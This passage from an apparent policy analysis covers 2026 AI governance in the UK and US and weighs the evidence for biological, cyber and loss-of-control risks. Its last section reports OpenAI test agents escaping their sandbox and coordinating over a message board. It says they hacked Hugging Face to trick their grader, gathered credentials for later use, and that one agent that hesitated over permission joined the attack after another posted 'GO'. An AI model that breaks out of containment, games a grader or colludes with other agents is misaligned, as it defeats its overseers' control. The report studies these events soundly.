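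The institute also did some of this work. In an experiment published in February 2024, researchers invented profiles of teenagers and asked a language model to recommend careers for them. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model suggested becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. When the parents were less well off, it suggested diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74% of the time. The institute chose careers because bad advice could affect what a person earns. It said it would build on the study and look more closely at how AI affects people's psychology and beliefs.

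Kyle's own wording, "doesn't centre on bias", is easier to defend than the government's other, much stronger claim that the institute "will not focus on bias". Bias was one topic within one of four priorities, and the institute's first tests of misuse concentrated on chemistry, biology and hacking. Ian Hogarth, who has chaired it from the start, said its focus had always been on security.

The institute's work since 2025 supports Kyle in other respects. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* announced grants of up to £200,000 under the institute's new name, including for research on the oversight and control of AI systems. The AI Security Institute's *About* page lists alignment, control and autonomy as research areas alongside cyber misuse. It also lists the resilience of society as more sectors adopt AI, and "human influence", which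 covers how AI could change people's views and reduce their autonomy.

The AI Security Institute has carried out research on AI's societal effects, so Birtwistle's fear that it might deal only with national security has turned out to be too pessimistic. In October 2026 it was featuring its large experiments on how chatbots persuade people, published in *Science*, next to a comparison of how well open and closed models can hack. Chris Summerfield, the Oxford neuroscientist who led the original work on societal effects, is now one of its research directors.

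The shift to security clearly left out bias. The institute lists neither bias nor discrimination among its example research areas. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle said his department was handling these issues through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports developing remedies for bias, and through its work on AI assurance. As he described them, neither involves testing frontier models before release. The institute has access to models before release, but the government told it not to focus on bias, so Birtwistle's question about who would do the work was fair.

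The institute moved closer to the centre of government in July 2026, when responsibility for it passed to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*. Three months later, the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre jointly issued the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

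### What changed at CAISI

CAISI kept most of its predecessor's central task. It still runs voluntary, unclassified tests of American models, deals with companies on the government's behalf, and works with the defence and intelligence agencies. That supports MacKenzie's view that the mission continued.

The differences are small but important. CAISI's list of tasks no longer includes civil rights or autonomy, although the words "such as" leave it free to study autonomy. The Action Plan also separately recommended research on interpretability, or how models reach their outputs, and the Institute for Law & AI thought that research would be useful for the security of frontier AI. The phrase "demonstrable risks" could also be restrictive, because loss of control was still mostly hypothetical in 2025 and a central purpose of testing is to find dangers before anyone has demonstrated them.

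CAISI's new duties also went beyond security. Lutnick wanted it to "evaluate and enhance" American AI innovation, resist foreign regulation and secure American dominance of international standards. An agency that promotes an industry while testing its products has a reason to avoid embarrassing findings, at least about American models. CAISI was also short of staff. When the Action Plan came out, Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was struggling as NIST lost the AI and cybersecurity researchers needed for evaluations.

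## What did the US government do in 2026 when models became a security matter?

At the start of 2026, the US government could ask AI developers to let it test their models, but Congress had never given it the power to approve or block a release. By the end of the year, it had blacklisted Anthropic as a military supplier, made the company withdraw its two best models for almost three weeks, and got OpenAI to delay the public release of a model. Officials used laws on government purchasing and exports against Anthropic, but only made a request to OpenAI.

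### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The first conflict was over who decides how the armed forces use a model. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei said on 26 February that these were the two unresolved issues in the contract talks.

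President Trump then ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, MeriTalk reported, and defence secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a "supply chain risk". According to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the label stops the department and its contractors from using Claude in their operations. Supply-chain concerns are usually that an enemy might hide spying tools or a kill switch in equipment the government buys, but Anthropic was an American company that had stated its terms openly.

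Anthropic sued twice because Hegseth relied on two statutes, and challenges under them go to different courts. A federal court in San Francisco suspended the designation under one statute on 26 March, as Anthropic (2026) noted in its brief in the other case. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin struck that designation down, ruling that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. She pointed out that the Pentagon had kept seeking to work with the company, which made little sense if Pentagon officials really feared sabotage.

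The other statute was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under it go only to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, explains that the case depended on a definition. The Act covers the risk that somebody will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system. Anthropic argued that this implies hostile intent. The majority read "manipulate" as meaning just skilful control, so a supplier's motives didn't matter. They also thought the department deserved more deference on questions of national security.

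The appeals court's majority accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the Act isn't aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

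The Pentagon's worry is fair because no commander wants software that refuses an order during an operation. But it could have bought from another company, and OpenAI signed a contract for classified work a day after the government moved against Anthropic. Henderson's reading also fits the Act's list better, because the list begins with sabotage and malice. CCIA, which represents technology companies with an obvious interest in the outcome, warns that the majority's reading could get a supplier blacklisted over ordinary licence terms.

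Anthropic petitioned the court again on 13 October. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### From Mythos to an executive order

Anthropic chose to restrict Claude Mythos Preview in April, but the model's hacking ability alarmed officials in Washington. Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity in May, then called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after technology executives objected. He told reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it," according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

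Trump signed a revised version of the executive order on 2 June. SiliconANGLE called it narrower than the May draft. A critic quoted in the LessWrong forum page *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* compared it with a leaked draft and found only one major difference, a cut in the government's review period from 90 days to 30. The critic still thought the order prepared the way for licensing.

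Much of Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about protecting computers. Trump gave agencies 30 days to strengthen the defences of their own systems. He told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could find software flaws and coordinate repairs. Rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities were to get better access to defensive tools, including some of the most capable models where appropriate.

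In Section 3, Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to develop a classified benchmark that tests how well a model can carry out or assist cyberattacks. They also had to choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, CISA and the president's science adviser. Officials share the results with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not know exactly what its model has to do to be covered.

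The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers, which would let a company do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners

The 30 days therefore come before the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. The order doesn't limit the time between the two releases.

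Under the final clause of Section 3, nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argued that Trump couldn't lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute anyway. But the clause limits only what Section 3 authorises, so officials could still restrict a model under another law, and they did so ten days later.

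### How Trump's order differs from Biden's

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Order 14409 as continuing an apparent shift from AI safety to AI security, but notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's Order 14110. The contrast between safety and security is slightly oversimplified, because Biden's reporting duties were already based on defence law and covered weapons and hacking. The orders differ more in how many dangers they cover and whether developers have to cooperate.

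| | Order 14110 (Biden, 2023) | Order 14409 (Trump, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | Help with CBRN weapons, powerful cyberattacks, evading human control | Advanced cyber capabilities |
| Which models count | More than 10^26 operations, until officials chose a better test | Those above a classified threshold, as decided by the NSA director |
| What developers do | Must report training plans, security measures and test results | May offer access for up to 30 days |
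| Other subjects | Civil rights, workers, consumers, privacy, competition and more | Government cyber defence, critical infrastructure, AI-assisted crime |

Under Trump's order, a model that could help design a pandemic virus but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. The Commerce Department, which ran Biden's reporting scheme and houses CAISI, has only a consulting role in Section 3. The Congressional Research Service also warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part, and noted that the order provided no new money.

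Trump's approach is better than Biden's in one respect. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls a benchmark of dangerous abilities a sturdier foundation than the compute threshold in Biden's order. Unlike that threshold, a good benchmark would catch a small model that is as good at hacking as a large one.

### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

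Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum meant to get AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies faster. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced Biden's October 2024 memorandum. Trump gave agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing rules so that staff could quickly get the most advanced models from several suppliers. He also told Hegseth to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war.

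Trump's memorandum didn't name Anthropic, but it made the Pentagon's position in the dispute policy for every supplier. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no "commercial entity or adversary" can disable an AI system that personnel depend on, or stop them from using it. The clause covers both because losing the system during a mission has much the same effect whoever disables it. As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" against the memorandum's policies. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year.

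The memorandum also forbids using AI for censorship, ideological bias or "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The privacy group EPIC dismissed the memorandum's references to civil liberties as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The surveillance clause doesn't resolve Anthropic's objection, because the Pentagon had always asked only for lawful uses, and Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance even where the law permits it.

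### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* announced two new models on 9 June. Fable 5 was the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026). At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States.

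Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says only that this was necessary "to ensure compliance". Blocking only some users would have been difficult, because prompts don't reveal a user's citizenship and Anthropic could hardly have checked it for every customer on a Friday evening. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, noted that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

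Officials became concerned after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told them that an Amazon researcher had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They feared that criminals could use it for cyberattacks. The letter gave no details, but Anthropic believed the method was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, this had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same.

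Anthropic's argument was about marginal risk. If other models on sale could find the same flaws, withdrawing Fable 5 protected nobody from them. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the problem down, but the government published no evidence against its claim. The company added that no developer could yet make a model impossible to jailbreak, so the same standard would halt almost every new release.

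#### Is using a chatbot an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a notice to one company that it now needs a licence to export something. According to Lawfare, such letters take effect at once, without the public consultation a new rule would need, and the department had used them before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Export law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export.

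The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the law extends this far. A deemed export requires someone to release the technology itself, such as its source code. A Fable user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the model's code or weights. The department's export bureau said in 2016 that potential access to a technology alone is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

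The department's best reply would probably be that rivals can distill a model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the rules exclude the machine-readable version of an ordinary program from deemed exports, even though programmers can work backwards from it to something like the source code. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should lead to a different result for a chatbot.

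The letter also cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter applied to people from every country and identified no military use. Biden officials had planned a clearer legal basis, an export category for model weights, but Trump's Commerce Department scrapped it in May 2025, saying the wider rule it belonged to stifled innovation.

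#### How access returned

On 26 June, commerce secretary Howard Lutnick let approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Four days later, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 began returning on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

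### OpenAI's delay and the secret framework

By then the government had intervened with a second company. OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said officials had asked it to limit the release. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*, citing Politico, reported that OpenAI had consulted the White House's science office and the National Cyber Director. Sam Altman called the delay "bad news". According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said it didn't think such a process "should become the long-term default".

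Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. The delay was short and OpenAI had agreed to it, but officials were influencing who could use a commercial model before they had finished writing the framework for such decisions.

The framework was due on 1 August. The administration reportedly completed it early that month but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Several senators had written to ask for details. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still didn't know which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. In early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that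 nothing had changed.

The order classified only the benchmark. Keeping it secret makes sense, because published hacking tests could help attackers, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on them. Those reasons don't explain why the administration also hid the rules on who takes part and how long a review lasts.

### The Accord and the request about cryptography

On 29 September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump, making voluntary commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general, so the Accord isn't only about AI that surpasses humans.

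Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reported the first dates for putting the Accord into practice, which the White House announced on 3 December. Six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose auditors before they know the standards. Reuters lists the six companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Some other sources name xAI instead of SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI business.

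The government also worried about what the companies were discovering with their models. In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. According to Digg's summary, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, the agency wanted a small team to do any further work in coordination with it. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found.

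The two companies responded on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop people from using their models to develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and they did not announce a pause.

### Is this a licensing system?

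Order 14409 lets developers decline to take part, and Trump ruled out any reading of Section 3 that would make approval compulsory. The order therefore didn't create a licensing system, which normally forbids people to do something until an official permits it.

Critics looked instead at what officials had done. On 29 June, when GPT-5.6 was still waiting for approval, Lee (2026) concluded that the US now had a de facto licensing system for models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* had already called the export directive the worst kind of licensing, because officials acted after the release and without an agreed threshold.

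Adam Conner made the fullest case that the government now sets the standard a model must meet, decides who can use it early, and tells companies when they can release it to the public. He made this case first for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, and then in Lawfare. He concedes that none of these steps alone creates a licensing system. But after the directive against Anthropic, any company that turned down a "voluntary" request had to consider that the government might issue a directive against it too.

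The evidence for this threat is circumstantial. Conner says OpenAI certainly took note of what had happened to Anthropic, but he cites no warning from an official. OpenAI presented its decision as part of its ongoing work with the government. Still, the request came only two weeks after the directive, and OpenAI's lawyers would have been negligent to ignore it.

From 12 to 30 June, Anthropic needed a licence under export law, not the June order, to let foreigners use its two best models. OpenAI needed no licence, but in practice it waited for approval. "De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description of what happened to both companies that summer. It is less clear whether the term fits the system that followed, because the government hasn't published the rules.

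The critics also disagree about what should replace it. Conner accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model, and he wants Congress to allow this temporarily, with public disclosure and court review. Anthropic likewise said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. RANE objects to the restrictions themselves, so a statute wouldn't resolve its concern that they could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad.

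## How good is the evidence for the dangers put first?

When American officials made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026, they feared criminals would use it for cyberattacks. The company frameworks and laws written since 2023 rest mostly on similar fears about weapons, hacking and loss of control. In 2023 Dario Amodei could offer the Senate little more than an extrapolation to support these fears. The evidence is much better now, but still weakest for biological weapons, the danger Amodei stressed most.

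### Marginal risk

Marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do without it, is the risk that matters for policy. Researchers measure it by giving one group a model and another group only ordinary tools, such as a search engine, and comparing how well the two groups perform. They call the gain from having the model "uplift".

Suppose 2% of would-be attackers succeed with a search engine and 3% with a chatbot. Banning the chatbot would prevent only one in three successful attacks, because the other two would succeed with a search engine. Someone who looked only at the 3% would think the ban had prevented all three.

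The added risk also depends on what defences remain. A model that writes convincing scam emails does less harm if spam filters still catch them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) turned this reasoning into a six-step procedure, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises. Assessors specify the threat, work out the existing risk and the existing defences, present evidence of the added risk, judge how hard it would be to defend against, and state their assumptions. When the procedure was applied to openly released models in 2024, it showed little added risk from automated searches for software flaws but considerable added risk from fake sexual images.

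Much of the published evidence gives a model's score, on a virology exam for example, without showing what a person with a search engine would have scored. In November, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) criticized most evaluations for still not measuring models systematically against such a baseline.

Choosing the baseline is also harder than it looks. Before releasing its model Beam, the AI developer Reflection ran a small trial of whether Beam helped novices plan a biological attack more than Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, did. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the results were not statistically significant and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Comparing a new model with an existing one works for deciding on a single release. But if ten releases in a row each make an attacker 10% more likely to succeed than the model before, the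 attacker's chance of success rises by a factor of about 2.6 without any single release looking alarming. Governments therefore also need a fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021 that OpenAI uses in its framework.

### Biological weapons

The first careful comparisons found that language models gave attackers little extra help. In January 2024 RAND published a study in which 15 small teams played attackers planning a biological attack. Some teams had a language model and the internet, and others had only the internet. Judges saw no significant difference between the two groups' plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) gives the result as p = 0.64, which means that if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time.

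OpenAI published a similar test the same month with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both studies were too small to rule out a moderate effect, and they tested models that are now obsolete.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against help with weapons. It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its threshold, though it had not concluded that the model had. In one of its trials, people drafting plans with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people without it. But a laboratory test with eight participants, which Anthropic also reported that year, had found no evidence of uplift. The decision was a reasonable precaution, but people who cite it as proof that Opus 4 was dangerous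 are claiming more than Anthropic did.

#### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public evidence. Their organisation, Active Site, recruited 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The participants attempted tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Active Site randomly assigned some participants to use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters off, while the others had only the internet. The people judging the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

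In the group with models, four people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. That difference is too small to mean anything. The models available included Opus 4, which had led Anthropic to add safeguards a month earlier.

Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to succeed, about 19% with the internet and 40% with models. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. The trial is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence that they made no difference.

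Growing cells in a dish is supposed to take practice, but 55% of the internet group and 69% of those with models managed it. This should worry people who rely on the difficulty of laboratory work. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor defence.

#### Why written tests look more alarming

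Tests on paper had very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions and wrote code. Those with models got about 17% right, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet. Accuracy rose a little over threefold, although the study describes the group with models as 4.16 times more accurate, which is a ratio of odds. The two groups scored about the same on only one test, which required long written answers on virology.

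Part of the explanation is that a model can't show anyone how to hold a pipette. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Novices are also bad at noticing when a model is wrong, and they don't know what to ask next. An expert can discard a bad suggestion, so a model may help a trained biologist much more than it helped the novices in these trials. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests even basic university training might make a difference.

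The trial also understates what newer models can do. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study for RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks, including how they chose materials for an experiment, a step they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 participants with models as having chosen correctly, but many of them had asked for several materials and then used the wrong ones, and only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked.

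Twelve people eventually succeeded at that task. If 56 people were in a position to succeed, 21% of them managed the hands-on work, but if only 29 were, 41% did. Bad advice therefore accounts for some of the failures that people had blamed on poor manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and respond better to badly worded questions.

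#### Newer results

AISI has reported more uplift than Active Site did. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute found that models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus, and checked this in a laboratory. It also said that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help. Their success alone doesn't establish marginal risk, since a few of Active Site's novices succeeded with only the internet.

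Even the models of autumn 2026 had trouble planning complete experiments. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tested them on planning routine DNA work from start to finish, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6%. Even with ten attempts at each of 50 protocol tasks, it solved only 36 of them. The failed plans usually looked convincing, and only someone who already knew the work could see the mistakes, so a novice would miss them.

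Developers have also started testing what a model can do without a novice. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out by itself. If automated laboratories become common, beginners' laboratory skills may matter less. Uplift has probably grown since mid-2025, but measuring the increase will take another large laboratory trial.

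### Cyberattacks

The evidence on hacking includes real attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers pretended to be doing defensive tests for a security firm, and broke into a small number of their targets. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. Claude also exaggerated its successes and sometimes invented passwords.

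The 80 to 90% figure measures how people and software divided the work, not marginal risk, because a state's hackers could have attacked thirty organisations without Claude, though perhaps more slowly and with more staff. Anthropic also left out the technical traces that security firms usually publish so that others can recognise an attack, and outside researchers complained that they couldn't check its account.

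#### How good is Mythos?

The claims about Claude Mythos Preview are easier to test. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates two skills that people often confuse, finding a flaw in software and exploiting it to make a computer do something it shouldn't. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them on exploitation, and concluded that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with an uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which some sceptics had considered just as good, was about three months ahead. Some of the sceptics had relied on results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos, or on tests so easy that both models scored close to the maximum.

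Epoch could not tell how much better Mythos was than earlier models at finding flaws. At 21 major organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid to run them for as long. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software that its maintainers had already scanned with other AI tools. Other users were more impressed, and Mozilla rated Mythos as highly as elite human researchers.

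*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by government testers at AISI, also reported significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. However, the journalist Quinn reported that AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems.

By December that reservation looked less reassuring. Two models had solved the hardest simulated network AISI had built, which contained no planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded by urging organisations to reassess their risk, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

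#### What attackers are doing

For most of 2026, there was better evidence of what models could do than of what criminals did with them. On 3 November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. But Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, noted that although AI was uncovering more flaws, experts had not yet seen a matching increase in attackers exploiting them.

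Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were using tools built for security testing, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The tools work fast, search exhaustively and cost little. One was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

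The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses being exploited were new, that the tools were noisy and easy to detect, and that good security practice would prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. The added risk comes from speed and volume, since an exposed password that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes.

This finding is more reassuring for a bank with a large security team than for a small hospital that has put off its updates, because attackers can now find such a hospital without spending much time or money. The finding also weakens the case for relying on limits on who can use the newest models, since many of these attackers used open models, which nobody can withdraw. Restrictions could still delay the kind of attack that AISI's latest tests point to, which good security practice may not stop so easily.

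### Loss of control

Loss of control was the most speculative of the three dangers until July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing how well several models could hack, with fewer safeguards than it uses in its public products. It ran many copies of each model as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, and meant to keep them offline and mostly apart from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found flaws in the surrounding software, got online and left messages for one another in a system meant for sharing files. They then broke into OpenAI's research network and Hugging Face's servers.

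OpenAI had given the agents 898 hacking exercises, 198 of which its models had never solved. The agents found a way to produce the answers without doing the exercises, but saw a risk that the automatic grader would detect this. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, told Fortune that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked so that they could trick it. The agents gained nothing from the attack because the grader didn't check for this kind of cheating.

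Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents recognised that they had no permission and refused. One hesitated for the same reason, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO".

OpenAI didn't notice for about a week that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI didn't find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July. An OpenAI team had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people handling security in July didn't grasp what that meant. OpenAI says that the monitoring it uses elsewhere would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents got into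 Hugging Face, but nobody had switched it on for these tests.

The incident was a real case of loss of control, a danger the British government called purely hypothetical in 2023. The objection that models misbehave only in artificial experiments also fails, because the incident involved the servers of a real company, Hugging Face.

The incident is much weaker evidence for the catastrophes that the extinction statement warned about. OpenAI had asked the models to hack, removed safeguards and given them enormous computing power for exercises that may have been impossible. In later tests, the setup it uses for ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to attack surrounding systems more than a hundredfold. The agents were mostly trying to pass a test, and OpenAI could still shut the runs down once it understood what was happening.

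Some agents, however, stopped working on their own exercises and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group later. People who worry about loss of control have long predicted that systems would seek power as a means to other goals, and this looks like a crude version of that.

The case isn't isolated. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic has described agents escaping their test environments to cheat. Marginal risk is hard to apply to such cases because there is no human attacker whose success rate can be compared with and without the model. Only the test's question about defences still applies, and in July OpenAI had left some of its best defences switched off.

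### Who produced the evidence, and who can check it?

Cyberattacks are the best documented of the three dangers, with real incidents, repeated tests by several organisations and public records of software flaws. For loss of control, there is one thoroughly investigated incident and many smaller ones. The most rigorous experiment was on biological risk, but its main result was negative, and the more worrying findings about that risk are harder to examine.

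| Danger | Strongest evidence | Who produced it | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | A randomised laboratory trial with no significant uplift; larger gains on written tests | Active Site, AISI, RAND, SecureBio and the developers | Hong and colleagues' methods and results; much less of AISI's and the companies' internal work |
| Cyberattacks | Benchmarks showing a jump in exploitation; a reported rise in real attacks | Epoch AI, AISI, the NCSC and the developers | Public benchmarks and records of flaws; few details of individual attacks |
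| Loss of control | The Hugging Face incident | OpenAI, Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research | Three published accounts, one of them from the victim; not the full records |

Even the independent work often depends on the companies. Epoch took many of its scores from developers' own reports. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, helped fund the Active Site trial and had a seat on its advisory board, though Hong and colleagues say funders had no authority over the design. The trial found no significant uplift, so the Forum's members probably weren't funding it only to spread alarm, but they also have products to sell, so their interests are mixed.

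The outside review of the Hugging Face incident shows how far such access can go. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. But their review covered events only up to 13 July. Over the next six days, agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, and the public has to rely on OpenAI's account of that period. OpenAI also hasn't published the exact instructions it gave the agents, which would help outsiders judge how much it had encouraged their behavior.

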